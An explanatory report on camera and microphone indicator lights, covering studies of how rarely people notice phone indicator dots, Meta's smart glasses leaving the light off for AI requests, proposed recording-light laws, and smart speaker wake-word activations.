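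In two of the four tasks, the app used a sensor openly, for a photo in WhatsApp and a voice call in Facebook Messenger. In the other two, it used a sensor for no visible reason, running the camera while participants posted a tweet and the microphone while they looked for a song on Spotify. The dot appeared in two of each participant's four tasks. Participants counted as detecting the sensor only if they reported that the app had used it and said when.

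| Sensor use | Detected it with the dot | Detected it without the dot |
|---|---|---|
| Open, camera | 53 of 57 | 58 of 63 |
| Open, microphone | 47 of 63 | 35 of 57 |
| Hidden, camera | 4 of 63 | 0 of 57 |
| Hidden, microphone | 2 of 57 | 0 of 63 |

When apps used a sensor openly, participants detected it 83% of the time with the dot and 78% without it, a difference that chance could easily produce (*p* = 0.33). For hidden use, the figures were 5% and 0%, just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.059). This *p*-value is hard to interpret because participants without the dot had no way to detect hidden use, and the researchers had excluded two who said they did. The 5% is more informative because it estimates *n* × *u* directly, since participants had to see the dot and connect it with a sensor.

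Distraction explains only part of the failure. After each task with a dot, participants looked at screenshots, one of which showed the dot, and could change their answers. Only 10 of the 114 who had missed a hidden sensor now identified it. The rest, even with no task to distract them, overlooked the dot or didn't take it as a sign that a sensor was on.

Guerra and colleagues then built a pop-up with a red camera or microphone icon, a line of text naming the app, and red bands that pulsed at the sides of the screen. It disappeared after five seconds. In a second experiment with 38 people, 16 of the 19 with the pop-up detected the hidden camera, compared with none of the 19 with the ordinary dot. For the hidden microphone, the figures were 11 and 4. Unlike the red symbol on the laptops, the pop-up included a written explanation, which probably helped. But everyone had just learned to expect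 it, and some had taken part in the first experiment, so people would probably detect less in everyday use.

Whether people notice an indicator also depends on how much attention they can spare. In *Visual Attention and Privacy Indicators in Android*, Guerra, Milanese and colleagues (2024) estimated where 29 university students looked on their phones during quizzes and fast games. An indicator appeared at the top of the screen for eight seconds each time. Students looked at or near the standard Android indicator for an average of 966 milliseconds during a quiz and 0 during a game. For a pulsing disk, the averages were 2,114 milliseconds and 225. In both tasks, students paid almost no attention to a small slider that moved along the top edge, so movement alone is not enough to make people look.

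The researchers attribute this to inattentional blindness, the failure to see something in plain view while concentrating on something else. Where people look is only a rough guide to what they notice, since they can see a dot out of the corner of an eye or look straight at it without registering it. Still, a malicious game might not need to camouflage the green dot, because its players may never look at it.

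Even people who see an indicator dot may not know what it means. In *I'm trying not to get hacked* (Johnson, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), seven adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities used a weather app on a phone that was recording sound and the screen. None of the six whose answers the researchers could interpret had noticed the microphone dot. When the researchers pointed it out, two people thought it was about Wi-Fi, one thought it was about charging, and one compared it to the light that shows whether a colleague is available. A woman who had come to support one of the participants said she had never known what it meant either. Interviews can also underestimate what people understand. One participant couldn't explain the red screen-recording sign but went into the phone's settings and turned the recording off.

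On an iPhone, according to Apple's *About the orange and green indicators in your iPhone status bar*, an orange indicator means an app is using the microphone, and a green one means an app is using the camera, with or without the microphone. Even someone who knows these official meanings can't tell from a green indicator whether the phone is picking up sound.

### Habituation

Habituation means responding less to something that keeps recurring. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes how it is thought to work. A person forms a mental model of a warning when they first see it. The brain compares later warnings with that model, and the person pays less attention to those that match. In brain scans reported in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues), activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply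 after only the second exposure to a warning.

Vance and colleagues scanned people on five consecutive working days and found that their attention to warnings declined over the week and recovered only partly overnight. In a three-week field experiment by the same team, people heeded phone apps' permission warnings less and less. Both declines were slower when the warnings kept changing in appearance, for example with a red background or a jiggling movement. People can also carry the habit of ignoring warnings from one system to another, according to *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023), so frequent alerts of other kinds may lead them to ignore a camera dot.

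This evidence comes from warnings and permission requests, which usually interrupt people and ask for a decision, while a small light does neither. None of the experiments with lights and dots followed people for weeks, and their results give only weak hints about habituation. Among the Android participants, 4 of the 33 who already used version 12 or later detected the hidden sensor, compared with 2 of the other 87. If habituation were the main cause of the low rates, people who saw the dot every day should have done worse, but too few people detected the sensor for the comparison to prove much. On the laptops, the share of participants who noticed the red symbol fell from 93% at its first appearance to 59% at its second. Participants had also turned from the screen to paper by then, so the drop may have had nothing to do with habituation.

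Habituation to indicators is plausible but unproven. Inattention is a better-supported explanation for the low rates, since people missed the dot minutes after learning about it.

### Signalling every use or only some

A light that comes on for every use of a camera will mostly signal uses that people expect, so they may learn to ignore it. A maker could respond by signalling only the uses that seem to matter most, and Meta has cited habituation as a reason to do this with its glasses. But leaving some uses out lowers *r*. If a laptop's light came on for only half of the camera's uses, the noticing rate would have to double, from 44.9% to 89.8%, to keep the same share of people informed. None of the experiments above shows that making a light come on less often raises noticing by nearly that much.

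If an indicator light signals only some of a camera's use, people also learn less from seeing the light off. In a hypothetical case where a camera runs half the time, and its light is on for half of that time and never by mistake, there is a one-in-three chance that the camera is running when the light is off.

People detected most open uses of a sensor without any dot, so they need the signal mainly for hidden ones. Signalling only unexpected uses would therefore be more sensible if software could recognise them. But an app that spies on its user won't declare it, and Guerra and colleagues point out that an operating system cannot know in advance when a particular app should be using a sensor.

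A better compromise is to signal every use but make only the start conspicuous, as the red symbol did before it shrank. This keeps *r* high and puts the strongest signal in the first few seconds, when people at the laptops looked up. But it would interrupt every video call, and people might get used to it. Varying its appearance could slow this down. A permission request can change colour because its text still explains it, but a light that kept changing colour would be harder to learn.

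### Bystanders and camera glasses

A phone's owner can look up what an indicator dot means, but a bystander first has to realise that a stranger's glasses contain a camera. Only 20% of adults in a Security.org survey were very confident they could recognise smart glasses in public, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Most Americans worry about being secretly recorded by smart wearables* (2026). A law requiring a visible recording indicator, which 85% of respondents favoured in Security.org's *2026 Smart Glasses Market Report and Adoption Statistics* (2026), would do little for people who don't notice the indicator.

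There is very little direct evidence on how often people notice and understand indicators. Brian X. Chen, a *New York Times* reporter, took 200 photos and videos with Ray-Ban Meta glasses on trains, on trails and in parks, and nobody looked at the light or confronted him. Pixel Envy's *Meta's Ray-Bans Are Alarming for Privacy in Private Spaces, Not in Public* argues that strangers rarely react to an obvious camera in such places either. Chen suggested that commenting on a stranger's glasses would be rude, so some people may have noticed and kept quiet. His experience shows that a wearer can film in public without being challenged, but not how often people notice the light.

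Researchers have mostly collected opinions. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, surveyed 293 potential bystanders and 232 current or potential wearers in China, after showing them where the light is and explaining how it works. Only 41.3% of the bystanders and 35.3% of the wearers considered it sufficient. The bystanders' reasons cover every part of the formula:

- A wearer can deliberately cover the light (41.3%), which lowers *r*.
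- The light is small and easy to overlook (41.6%) or invisible in bright surroundings (38.6%), which lowers *n*.
- It means nothing to people who don't know the device (37.5%), which lowers *u*.

These percentages show what share of people raised each problem, not how often it occurs. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a literature survey, notes a similar limitation in another study, which relied on wearers' experiences and accounts of bystanders and did not measure detection.

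*Wearable AR in Everyday Contexts* (2025), a study of YouTube videos, found that Ray-Ban Meta users complained that the white recording light was too subtle in daylight and that people expect a recording light to be red. In *Privacy, built in every pair*, Meta promises "a light you can't miss" and says it tested the brightness so that the light would be visible by day. Both could be accurate, because a light can be bright enough for someone looking for it to see, yet go unnoticed by people who aren't.

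Sound could reach people who are looking elsewhere, and 71.7% of the bystanders whom Wang and colleagues surveyed wanted sound alerts. In *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality*, Bukhari, Sajid and colleagues (2025) asked seven students to rate written descriptions of five signals for headsets and glasses. The students gave purely visual signals low ratings for situations where a bystander is busy, such as filling in a form at a bank. In such privacy-sensitive situations, they preferred signals that combined several channels, such as light, sound and phone alerts. These results are a reason to test combined signals, but they don't show that the signals work, because the team had calculated that it needed 28 participants and nobody tried a working device. Phone alerts would also miss anyone whose phone could not receive them.

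Some people might not trust a light even if they noticed and understood it. *Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security* (Do, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that many people distrust webcam lights, partly because of news stories about hackers who disabled them. People tend to trust a lens cover more. According to Bukhari and colleagues, participants in an earlier study of wearable cameras also preferred shutters to lights. A shutter on glasses would have to be large enough for a stranger to see from a normal distance.

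An indicator that bystanders notice easily is also likely to disturb the people around the wearer, which Wang and colleagues call a trade-off between visibility and disruption. In the six situations they described, 52% to 80% of bystanders said they would avoid the camera if they encountered someone recording. A wearer who wants natural-looking footage therefore has a reason to prefer a light that few people notice.

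## Smart glasses: which uses of the camera the light reports

On Meta's newer camera glasses, the recording light comes on when the wearer takes a photo or video. It usually stays dark when the wearer asks Meta AI, the built-in assistant, about something in view, although the camera takes a picture then too. A stranger who assumes that a dark light means the camera isn't taking pictures will sometimes be wrong, even if the light works and nobody has tampered with it.

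### Meta's argument for leaving the light off

Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025), a short policy paper, divides the camera's uses in two. Active capture means taking photos and videos to keep, either to share them or "to remember something you saw". AI features use the camera to answer a question about the wearer's surroundings, for example whether a sign allows parking or what to cook with the food on a shop's shelves. The light signals active capture, including live streaming, and stays off for AI features. Meta's reasoning has three premises:

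1. Bystanders mainly want to know about pictures that the wearer keeps, because the wearer may share them.
2. People stop noticing a signal that is on too much, so a light that came on for every AI request would make them less likely to notice when someone is taking a photo.
3. Meta protects bystanders in other ways while the light is off, for example by removing "key identifiable information".

The rule has exceptions. The first Ray-Ban Meta glasses, launched in 2023, light up for every use of the camera. Meta attributes this to "the device architecture" and doesn't elaborate. Sunglass Hut's *Privacy on Meta AI glasses*, a 2026 guide for shop staff, says the light also stays on throughout a live AI session, a continuous conversation in which the assistant can use the camera. So the light doesn't always mean that the wearer is capturing photos or videos for later, although Meta writes that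 bystanders who see it can trust that it does. On a 2023 pair, it may be on only because the wearer asked the assistant to identify a houseplant.

How often the light is wrong depends on what people take it to mean. Suppose a wearer uses the camera 20 times in a day, five times for photos and 15 times for AI questions, and the light always follows Meta's rule. Its false denial rate is zero if people take it to mean that the wearer is taking a photo to keep, but 75% if they take it to mean that the camera is in use.

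Bystanders would have trouble learning from Meta's public descriptions that the light reports only some uses of the camera. On its product page *What are smart glasses and how do AI glasses differ?*, Meta says that the light comes on during recording to indicate to others "that the camera is on". The questions and answers it published in July 2026 more carefully tie the light to content for the wearer's gallery, but they mislead by omission because they never mention that the camera also works with the light off. In the same answers, Meta defends using a light by pointing out that people know such lights from laptop cameras. But a laptop's light normally comes on whenever the camera is in use, so that familiarity encourages people to assume that the glasses' camera is off when the light is off.

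### A menu and a stranger

Meta gives translating a menu as an example of a harmless AI request. Suppose a man in a restaurant says, "Hey Meta, translate this menu," while a stranger sits facing him at the next table. UploadVR, a news site about headsets and glasses, reports that an ordinary request like this makes the glasses take a picture, which may include the stranger.

The system has perceived her, because Meta AI has received a picture with her in it. The light would have come on if the man were wearing the 2023 model, but it stays dark on newer glasses.

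Meta has also recorded her. According to Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?*, Meta stores the pictures that its AI features take, although they never appear in the wearer's camera roll. It records what the wearer says to the assistant and saves a transcript. If the stranger was talking at the time, the recording may include her voice.

It is less clear whether the assistant remembers her. The assistant can use the picture while it answers, but a copy on Meta's servers doesn't mean the assistant could retrieve it a week later.

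| | Photo for the gallery | Picture for translating a menu |
|---|---|---|
| Light on the 2023 Ray-Ban Meta | On | On |
| Light on newer models | On | Off |
| Where the picture goes by default | The wearer's glasses, then their phone | Meta's servers |
| Can the wearer find it in the gallery? | Yes | No |
| Who may see it | The wearer and anyone they share it with | Meta's systems and sometimes its contractors |

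The man could also have taken a photo with the capture button and then asked the assistant about it, a method Meta describes on a help page. Because this method starts with an ordinary photo, the light should flash. The assistant could then give the same translation from much the same picture, but the stranger would have had a warning.

She may have heard him say "Hey Meta". A spoken request is also a signal, which someone who takes a photo by pressing a button doesn't give. But it works only for people who are within earshot and know that a request about a menu involves a camera.

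### Do bystanders mainly care about pictures the wearer keeps?

There is good reason to worry about what wearers keep and share. *People are going to extreme lengths to stop themselves from being filmed* (Hong, 2026) describes a University of Sydney study of more than 350 videos in which "pick-up artists" approached women in public. The researchers classified the behaviour in 60% of the videos as potentially harassing, and in 43% the women were subjected to derogatory commentary. Wearers had to save or stream footage to make such videos, and Meta's rule requires the light for both.

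Bystanders may still care about pictures taken only for AI assistance. Meta's paper cites no survey of bystanders, and its contrast between saving a picture and merely getting assistance leaves out Meta's own copy. Dark Reading's *Meta's AI-Powered Ray-Bans Portend Privacy Issues* quotes an earlier Meta FAQ, which said that "All photos processed with AI are stored and used to improve Meta products" and that Meta would train its AI on them. Yet Meta's lighting rule depends on the idea that AI features use the camera only "in the moment".

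Meta told Engadget that, by default, gallery photos and videos stay on the wearer's device unless the wearer shares them. An optional setting called "Cloud media", which some features require, keeps copies on Meta's servers for 30 days. The digital rights group EFF advises owners to turn it off. But wearers cannot keep a picture from Meta if they use the camera with Meta AI, because the company's servers process it.

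Some strangers would probably mind a photo on an acquaintance's phone more than a copy in a data centre, and others would mind the copy more. If a light comes on only for the photo, its designer has decided for all of them which one they are told about. Hong found people worried about how to keep what they do in public off a company's servers. Jim Waldo, a Harvard computer scientist, told Hong that companies are making the technology safe for the consumer but not "for the people around the consumer".

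### Would a light for AI requests dull people's attention?

People may well get used to a light they see constantly, though the evidence for this comes from studies of warnings and permission requests, not indicator lights. Even if they do, this is a poor justification for Meta's rule. Meta says it is worried about a light that blinks "for extended periods", but an AI request that needs one picture would need only one short flash, the same as a photo. Live AI sessions do last a long time, and the light stays on during them.

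A more plausible version of the worry is that frequent flashes would habituate people to the light, since someone who asks 30 questions a day would set off 30 extra flashes. But one wearer's flashes would be spread over many strangers, each of whom might see one or two. The wearer's family and colleagues would see far more. So would everybody else if most people on a train wore such glasses, which is less far-fetched than it once was, given how many pairs Meta now sells.

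Meta has other ways to keep photos noticeable besides leaving the light off for AI requests. It had already enlarged the light from 0.9 mm on the older Ray-Ban Stories to 2 mm on the Ray-Ban Meta and given it a livelier blinking pattern. It could use a different pattern for AI requests, such as a single dim pulse, although bystanders would then have to learn two meanings, and many don't know the first. Meta is also well placed to test whether leaving the light off helps, because its 2023 glasses light up for every camera use and its later ones don't. Researchers could compare how often people around each model notice a photo, but the paper reports no such comparison.

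### Does Meta remove what identifies people?

Meta does not specify in its paper which details it removes, at what stage, or how often the removal fails. Its statements to reporters mostly concern what human reviewers see. According to eWeek's *Meta AI Glasses Footage Reviewed by Humans, Including Intimate Moments*, Meta told the BBC that it filters material before review, for example by blurring faces. Blurring would keep reviewers from recognising a stranger, but the statement does not show that Meta deletes the unblurred original.

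Most of what is known about the review comes from an investigation by the Swedish newspapers *Svenska Dagbladet* and *Göteborgs-Posten*. The newspapers reported on February 27, 2026 that workers in Kenya were seeing personal footage from Ray-Ban glasses, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses*. The workers were annotators at an outsourcing firm called Sama, where they labeled pictures so that an AI system could learn from them. "We see everything, from living rooms to naked bodies," one of them told the newspapers (Fortune, 2026). In one case, a pair of glasses on a bedside table filmed the wearer's partner, who had never agreed to it. Sources in the investigation also said that the blurring sometimes failed.

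Such pictures may have reached reviewers in more than one way. Fortune describes users who had opted in to sharing data for AI training. UploadVR suggests another route, in which the glasses wrongly detect the words "Hey Meta" and take a picture that the wearer never asked for. The change that made ordinary questions trigger the camera also made these accidents much more likely, and where live AI is available, they can include video clips. On newer glasses, the light would normally stay off during an accidental picture, so even the wearer could miss it. Meta says that it removes voice recordings from false activations within 90 days of detecting them, but that limit would not apply to false activations it never detects.

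Even perfect face-blurring would not hide what people are doing or other private details. *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a lawsuit against Meta alleging that reviewers watched people changing clothes, using the bathroom, having sex and handling financial information. Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that a wearer may have agreed to let Meta review shared material, but the bystanders in it may not have agreed to anything.

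Meta later ended its contract with Sama, and 1,108 workers received six days' notice. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract* reports that British and Kenyan regulators opened investigations. In July 2026, contractors still sometimes reviewed what wearers shared with Meta AI, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Sunglass Hut's guide reports that Meta began using interactions with the assistant by people in the European Union to improve its AI on May 27, 2026.

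The third premise is therefore the weakest. Filtering can reduce the harm from a picture, but the people in it can't check that it worked. Unlike a light, filtering also comes too late to give them the chance to turn away or object.

### The "super sensing" prototype

In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Meta was testing glasses that would collect sound continuously and take a photo every few seconds. Wearers could then ask the assistant what they had seen or heard, or have it recall their day. According to MacRumors' summary of the report, *Meta's 'Super Sensing' Prototype Glasses Quietly Record Everything* (2026), executives did not want the light on while these features ran.

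In one version of the plan, neither Meta nor the wearer would keep the raw sound and pictures. The system would extract information from them and upload it for Meta's AI to search. Supporters inside the company consider this approach less intrusive. The company was also discussing whether to train its models on data from the glasses.

Discarding the pictures would prevent some harms, such as a stranger's photo turning up on social media. But a line of text can be as revealing as a picture. If a neighbour mentions her divorce and the system extracts that fact, the assistant could repeat it months later. The system would have sensed and remembered her, and recorded her in extracted form, while the light stayed off.

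Super sensing also undermines the distinction behind Meta's lighting rule. Meta counts a picture taken "to remember something you saw" as active capture, which turns the light on, and helping people remember what they saw is the main purpose of super sensing. The concern about habituation is stronger here than for single questions, because a light that blinked all day could no longer show when someone started filming. It would still accurately show that the camera was in use, and without it people would have no visible warning.

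The report suggests that Meta could add these features to glasses already in use through a software update. A bystander who had learned what it means when the light is off on a particular model could then be wrong the next day, even though the glasses look the same.

Meta told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it does not comment on internal prototypes, and pointed to its Aria research glasses as an example of helping people "without capturing photos and videos the way traditional cameras work". The plan could still change. The story appeared in the same week as news of Meta's new protection to stop wearers from disabling the light. Mark McCreary, a lawyer at Fox Rothschild, called that protection a positive step but thought it was odd given the prototype, in which Meta leaves the light off.

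### Laws that would require a light

Pennsylvania's House Bill 2603, which State Representative Joe Ciresi introduced in 2026, would require wearable recording devices to have a "visual indicator", which the bill defines as a light or device that "indicates that the device is capturing sound or video" (Littlechild, 2026, *New Proposed Law Aims To Put A Recording Light*). Sellers would have to give buyers separate documentation on the rules, and nobody could use an accessory to stop the indicator from working. The bill has narrow exceptions, including one for police officers during lawful criminal investigations.

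*Smart Glasses Would Legally Require a Recording Light Under Proposed Law* (Pero, 2026) quotes the proposed law's central passage, which would forbid capturing sound or video of people without their actual knowledge if the device has no indicator or if the indicator "has been permanently or temporarily disabled". Pero notes that most smart glasses already have an indicator light.

The bill's wording leaves unclear whether it would protect the stranger behind the menu. A single still picture may not count as "video", and a light may not count as "temporarily disabled" if it works but the manufacturer's software leaves it off during AI requests. If a court decided that neither counts, the bill would change nothing for her. Super sensing would be easier to bring under the bill, because those glasses would capture sound continuously.

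The bill was waiting for a committee's report in early June. *Newsom agrees smart glasses need privacy rules* (Sataua, 2026) reports that in October a Pennsylvania House committee advanced a bill that would require visible recording indicators and bar devices from using biometric data to identify people other than the user. The state's two-year legislative session ended on November 30, so any bill that had not passed by then would have to start again.

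California came closer with Senate Bill 1130, by State Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes, which passed the legislature and would have required an indicator on wearable devices sold from 2028. The light, sound or other signal had to be prominent enough to alert a reasonable person nearby. Few people notice small lights, so a manufacturer might have had trouble meeting that standard. The bill would also have prohibited disabling indicators and made it a crime to record people without explicit consent in places of business where they reasonably expect privacy. Offenders would have faced up to a year in jail, a fine of up to $1,500, or both. Like the Pennsylvania bill, it applied to capturing sound or video, so it might not have covered a still picture taken for an AI request.

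Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 30, 2026 (Austin, 2026, *Newsom vetoes measure that would have penalized the use of smart glasses*, Associated Press). He objected mainly that its definition of a wearable recording device was too broad. He wrote that it could cover some smartwatches and other everyday devices and cause "significant confusion and unintended consequences". He also pointed out that California already bans recording people without consent where they expect privacy, and recording confidential conversations. But he accepted that reports of invasive uses "demand a legislative response". When Sataua asked in October whether he would support a narrower bill, his office pointed to the veto message. Reyes's office did not answer questions about trying again.

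Newsom's objection that the bill was too broad is a fair criticism of the drafting, which a new bill could fix. He is only partly right that the bill duplicates existing law. Existing law overlaps with its ban on secret recording, but the laws he cited do not require manufacturers to warn the people being recorded.

A Louisiana law enacted in 2026 requires people wearing smart glasses to tell those they are talking with when they are recording or transcribing, with some exceptions. The law therefore covers transcription, a use of AI that a camera light might not report. But it depends on the wearer's honesty, and it protects only people in direct conversation, so the wearer need not tell a stranger at the next table.

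New York State has banned eyewear and headwear that can record sound or video, including prescription glasses with a camera, from all 1,240 of its courts, effective July 20, 2026. *Smart glasses privacy reckoning* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people must hand such glasses to court officers and that lawyers and staff are not exempt. The ban works even if nobody understands the recording light, but someone still has to recognise the glasses at the door. It also deprives people with poor sight of glasses they may depend on to read a sign or find a seat.

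### Is existing law enough?

Ambrose (2026), in *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses*, argues that rules written specially for glasses are premature. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, published the article. All 50 states have laws on recording conversations, many from the 1960s, and people once had similar fears about phone cameras and cameras in general. Someone with a phone can stream video all day with no warning light. Ambrose does see a gap in the law on selling stickers and other accessories that defeat the light, and suggests treating them like jammers that block police speed guns or covers that hide a number plate from toll cameras. For wider privacy problems, Ambrose favours a comprehensive federal law over rules for a single device.

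TechNet, a trade association whose members include Meta, Google and Amazon, made a similar case against the California bill. The argument is strongest for deliberate misuse, because secretly filming in a changing room is illegal whatever the camera looks like, and requiring a light on every pair of glasses would not deter someone willing to cover it.

The main reply is that people cannot object to recording they don't know about. Gene Kang, a lawyer at Rivkin Radler, told Hong that a person facing a raised phone knows what is happening, so one might argue that they consented by saying nothing. Consent is much harder to assume with glasses, and someone filmed without knowing it might have a legal claim. This partly supports Ambrose, since the claim would arise under existing law. But a person has to find out about a recording before suing over it, and a gallery video that later appears online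 is far easier to discover than a picture in a company's training data.

Existing law is also poorly suited to recording that the manufacturer builds into the product. MacRumors notes that several states prohibit recording other people's conversations without consent, and that with super sensing it is unclear whether the wearer or Meta would be liable. Ambrose's ban on accessories, such as stickers that hide the light, wouldn't help either, because the software never turns the light on. A law addressing this would have to specify which uses of the camera must turn on the light, including when only an AI system receives the pictures.

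Some buyers may prefer glasses with no camera. Meta began shipping such a pair, the Ray-Ban Audio glasses, on October 13, 2026, and TechSpot's *Meta's new smart glasses skip the cameras* (2026) describes them as handling music, calls and AI functions. They can't take pictures, but they still need a microphone for calls and spoken requests, and a stranger may find it hard to tell them from glasses that can film.

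## Voice assistants and home robots

A smart speaker such as Amazon's Echo keeps its microphone on all day so that people can start it by voice. It checks the sound around it for a wake word, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri", and normally sends sound to the company's servers only after detecting one. Its light shows when it is sending sound, so the light stays dark for nearly all the time the microphone is on.

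### From the wake word to a stored recording

To find out what happens at each step, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, took control of a first-generation Echo and decrypted its traffic. It worked as follows:

1. The speaker held the last moments of sound in a short buffer. A small detector, less than 2 MB in size, compared them with the wake word and gave a score between 0 and 1.
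2. If the score was above 0.57, the light came on and the speaker began to upload sound, including about half a second from before the wake word. A score between 0.1 and 0.57 counted as a near miss, with no light and no upload.
3. Amazon's servers checked for the wake word again with a more powerful system. If they didn't find it, they told the speaker to stop. The light went out one or two seconds after it had come on.
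4. If the servers did find the wake word, the speaker kept uploading while they transcribed the request and prepared an answer. The light changed its pattern, and the servers told the speaker to stop sending sound while it played the answer.
5. The light went out. Amazon could still have the recording and the transcript, and staff might listen to the recording.

"Always listening" is therefore true only of the first step, in which the microphone senses everything within range, because the later steps happen only after an activation. Suppose an Echo uploads sound for 10 minutes a day. If people take the light being off to mean that the microphone is off, the false denial rate is 1,430 out of 1,440 minutes, or about 99%. If they take it to mean that the speaker isn't uploading sound, the rate is close to zero. Schönherr and colleagues confirmed that the Echo sent microphone sound only while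 its light was on, and their analysis of network traffic suggested the same for every other brand they tested except Xiaomi. The Xiaomi speaker seemed to upload near misses with its light off, apparently so that the servers could override its detector.

The Echo's light also covered only sound. To avoid reacting to television adverts, the Echo compared the sound it picked up with a list of 50 audio fingerprints, mostly from adverts for Amazon's own products, and periodically reported the matches to Amazon. A match contains no speech, but it can reveal what a household is watching.

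The light also could not show how long companies kept recordings. In 2020 Amazon and Google let customers choose between 3 and 18 months. Apple kept recordings for up to 24 months under a random identifier, and Microsoft said only that it would keep them "as long as necessary". Many people first learned about step 5 in the summer of 2019, when the media reported that employees were listening to recordings to transcribe and label them. After the uproar, many companies paused the practice.

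### How often speakers activate by accident

If Amazon raised the detector's threshold, owners would have to repeat themselves more often, and if Amazon lowered it, more ordinary speech would set off the speaker. The Echo used a lower threshold, 0.43, while it was playing music or in a call, presumably because the wake word is harder to pick out then.

In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) measured how often smart speakers activate without a wake word. They put seven speakers in a soundproofed cabinet and played them 134 hours of Netflix shows, with more than a million words of dialogue. They did this twice in the United States and twice in Britain. A camera filmed the speakers' lights, while the team recorded network traffic and checked the activation logs that Amazon and Google show to customers. They counted an activation as accidental if the exact wake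 word did not appear in the subtitles within 20 seconds.

Dubois and colleagues' headline figure of 0.95 accidental activations an hour is a maximum, which an Echo Dot with the wake word "Echo" reached during one series, *Riverdale*. The worst speaker overall, Harman Kardon's Invoke with Microsoft's Cortana assistant, had 54 distinct accidental activations over 134 hours of content, or about 0.4 an hour. Press reports in early 2020 gave a figure of up to 19 a day, based on a preliminary analysis that Dubois and colleagues have since replaced.

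Schönherr's team ran a similar test with 11 smart speakers and 312 hours of English-language television, news and recorded speech. The two studies used some of the same speakers but got very different results.

| | Dubois and colleagues | Schönherr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 134 hours, played twice in each country | 312 hours, played twice |
| Related words, such as "Alexander" for "Alexa" | Counted as accidental | Excluded |
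| Needed to recur when replayed | No | Yes, at least once in ten replays |
| Apple HomePod | 51, or 0.38 per hour of content | 8, or 0.03 |
| Harman Kardon Invoke | 54, or 0.40 | 197, or 0.63 |

The stricter rules in the second study could explain part of the HomePod's lower count, especially since Dubois and colleagues found that most accidental activations rarely recurred when they replayed the same audio. But the same rules applied to the Invoke, whose count was higher, so the speakers' software and the choice of programmes probably mattered too. Both studies show that accidental activations happen regularly near a television, but neither gives a rate that an owner could apply to an ordinary kitchen.

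Some triggers are easy to understand. "A lesson" activated Alexa, "commuter" activated an Echo set to "Computer", and "a city" activated Siri. Others, such as a car horn in *The Simpsons*, would be hard for an owner to predict. Actors in the Netflix shows also said "computer" 60 times but set off a speaker only 12 times.

The servers' second check limits how much speech is uploaded by accident. Only 8 of the Invoke's 197 accidental activations also got past Microsoft's servers, but for some other wake words about half did. The company still receives a second or two of speech when the servers reject an activation, and can receive 10 seconds or more when they accept it, which is long enough to include a private remark.

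Dubois and colleagues also compared the speakers' signals with one another. On the Amazon and Google speakers, the light and the company's log agreed on 96.4% to 99.3% of accidental activations. In four cases, however, the light came on but the log had no entry, and in three of those the network traffic suggested that the speaker had sent sound. The company may have discarded the sound, or it may have kept it without logging it, in which case the log falsely indicated that there was no recording. Four cases are very few, but a customer could not find them by checking the log. The comparison also provides little evidence about uploads made without the light, because the team had no access to the speakers' internal state and could not rule out activations that its methods missed.

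### Newer assistants

Better speech recognition has not ended the problem. Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav (2026), in *Not All Speech Is Intent*, a paper from Samsung's research arm, call accidental activation a persistent challenge. They tested a language model that reads the transcript after an activation, along with details of the sound and the device, and decides whether the person meant to speak to the assistant. On its own, at one of the settings they tested, the model caught 25% of accidental activations. It caught 41% when it could also draw on patterns from earlier mistakes, such as occasions when the user had said "stop" or ignored the answer. That still left 59% undetected. (About a third of the 3,667 interactions in the test were accidental, but this is how the researchers' dataset was made up, not how often it happens in people's homes.)

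This kind of filter works only once a transcript exists, so it prevents an unwanted answer but not the sensing. It may also make accidental activations harder to notice. When an assistant suddenly answers the television, it is annoying, but everyone in the room learns that the microphone picked them up. Saraswat and colleagues' filter suppresses the answer silently, which leaves the light as the main clue.

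Assistants without a wake word also pick up speech that isn't meant for them. In *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures*, Schneider, Mercier and colleagues (2026) studied a smartwatch assistant for older and chronically ill people in German-speaking countries. Its microphone opens when the wearer touches the screen or when the assistant asks something, for example in a reminder to drink water. Over six months, more than 500 people used it, and it failed to understand 6% to 7% of the input it received. After removing duplicates, the researchers labelled 3,030 of these failures and found that 71% were speech not meant for the assistant, often longer fragments of conversation or background broadcasts. If that share held for all the failures, unintended speech would make up 4% to 5% of all input. The true figure could be higher, because the study left out background speech that the assistant mistook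 for a valid request.

Newer designs also blur the steps that a speaker's light is meant to distinguish. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes systems that listen while they talk, start to prepare an action before the user has finished speaking, and keep what they learn for later sessions. The old Echo stopped sending sound while it spoke, so its "speaking" pattern also meant that the upload had ended. On a system that sends sound while it speaks, the same pattern would mislead people who had learned the old meaning. An accidental activation could also have a longer-lasting effect if the assistant stored an overheard remark as one of the user's preferences.

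Always-on pendants process the wearer's conversations throughout the day and have no wake word, so a light that marks activations would be useless on them. A light that shows when the device is sensing would have to stay lit all day, as it would on Meta's "super sensing" prototype.

### What owners believed and what companies promised

Many owners don't understand well what happens after the light goes out. *Bots can Snoop* (2024), a paper on chatbots in group conversations, cites research by Lau and colleagues that found widespread misunderstanding among smart speaker users and little use of the privacy controls. In *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users* (2019), Malkin and colleagues surveyed 116 owners of Amazon and Google speakers and found that almost half did not know the companies were storing their recordings permanently.

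Owners who did use the controls could not always rely on them. In May 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely by default. It also alleged that when parents asked for recordings to be deleted, Amazon failed to remove the transcripts from all its databases. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million but denied breaking the law. If the second allegation was correct, the delete function gave parents a false denial whether or not the speaker's light worked, because a recording disappeared from their view while Amazon still had the child's words in writing.

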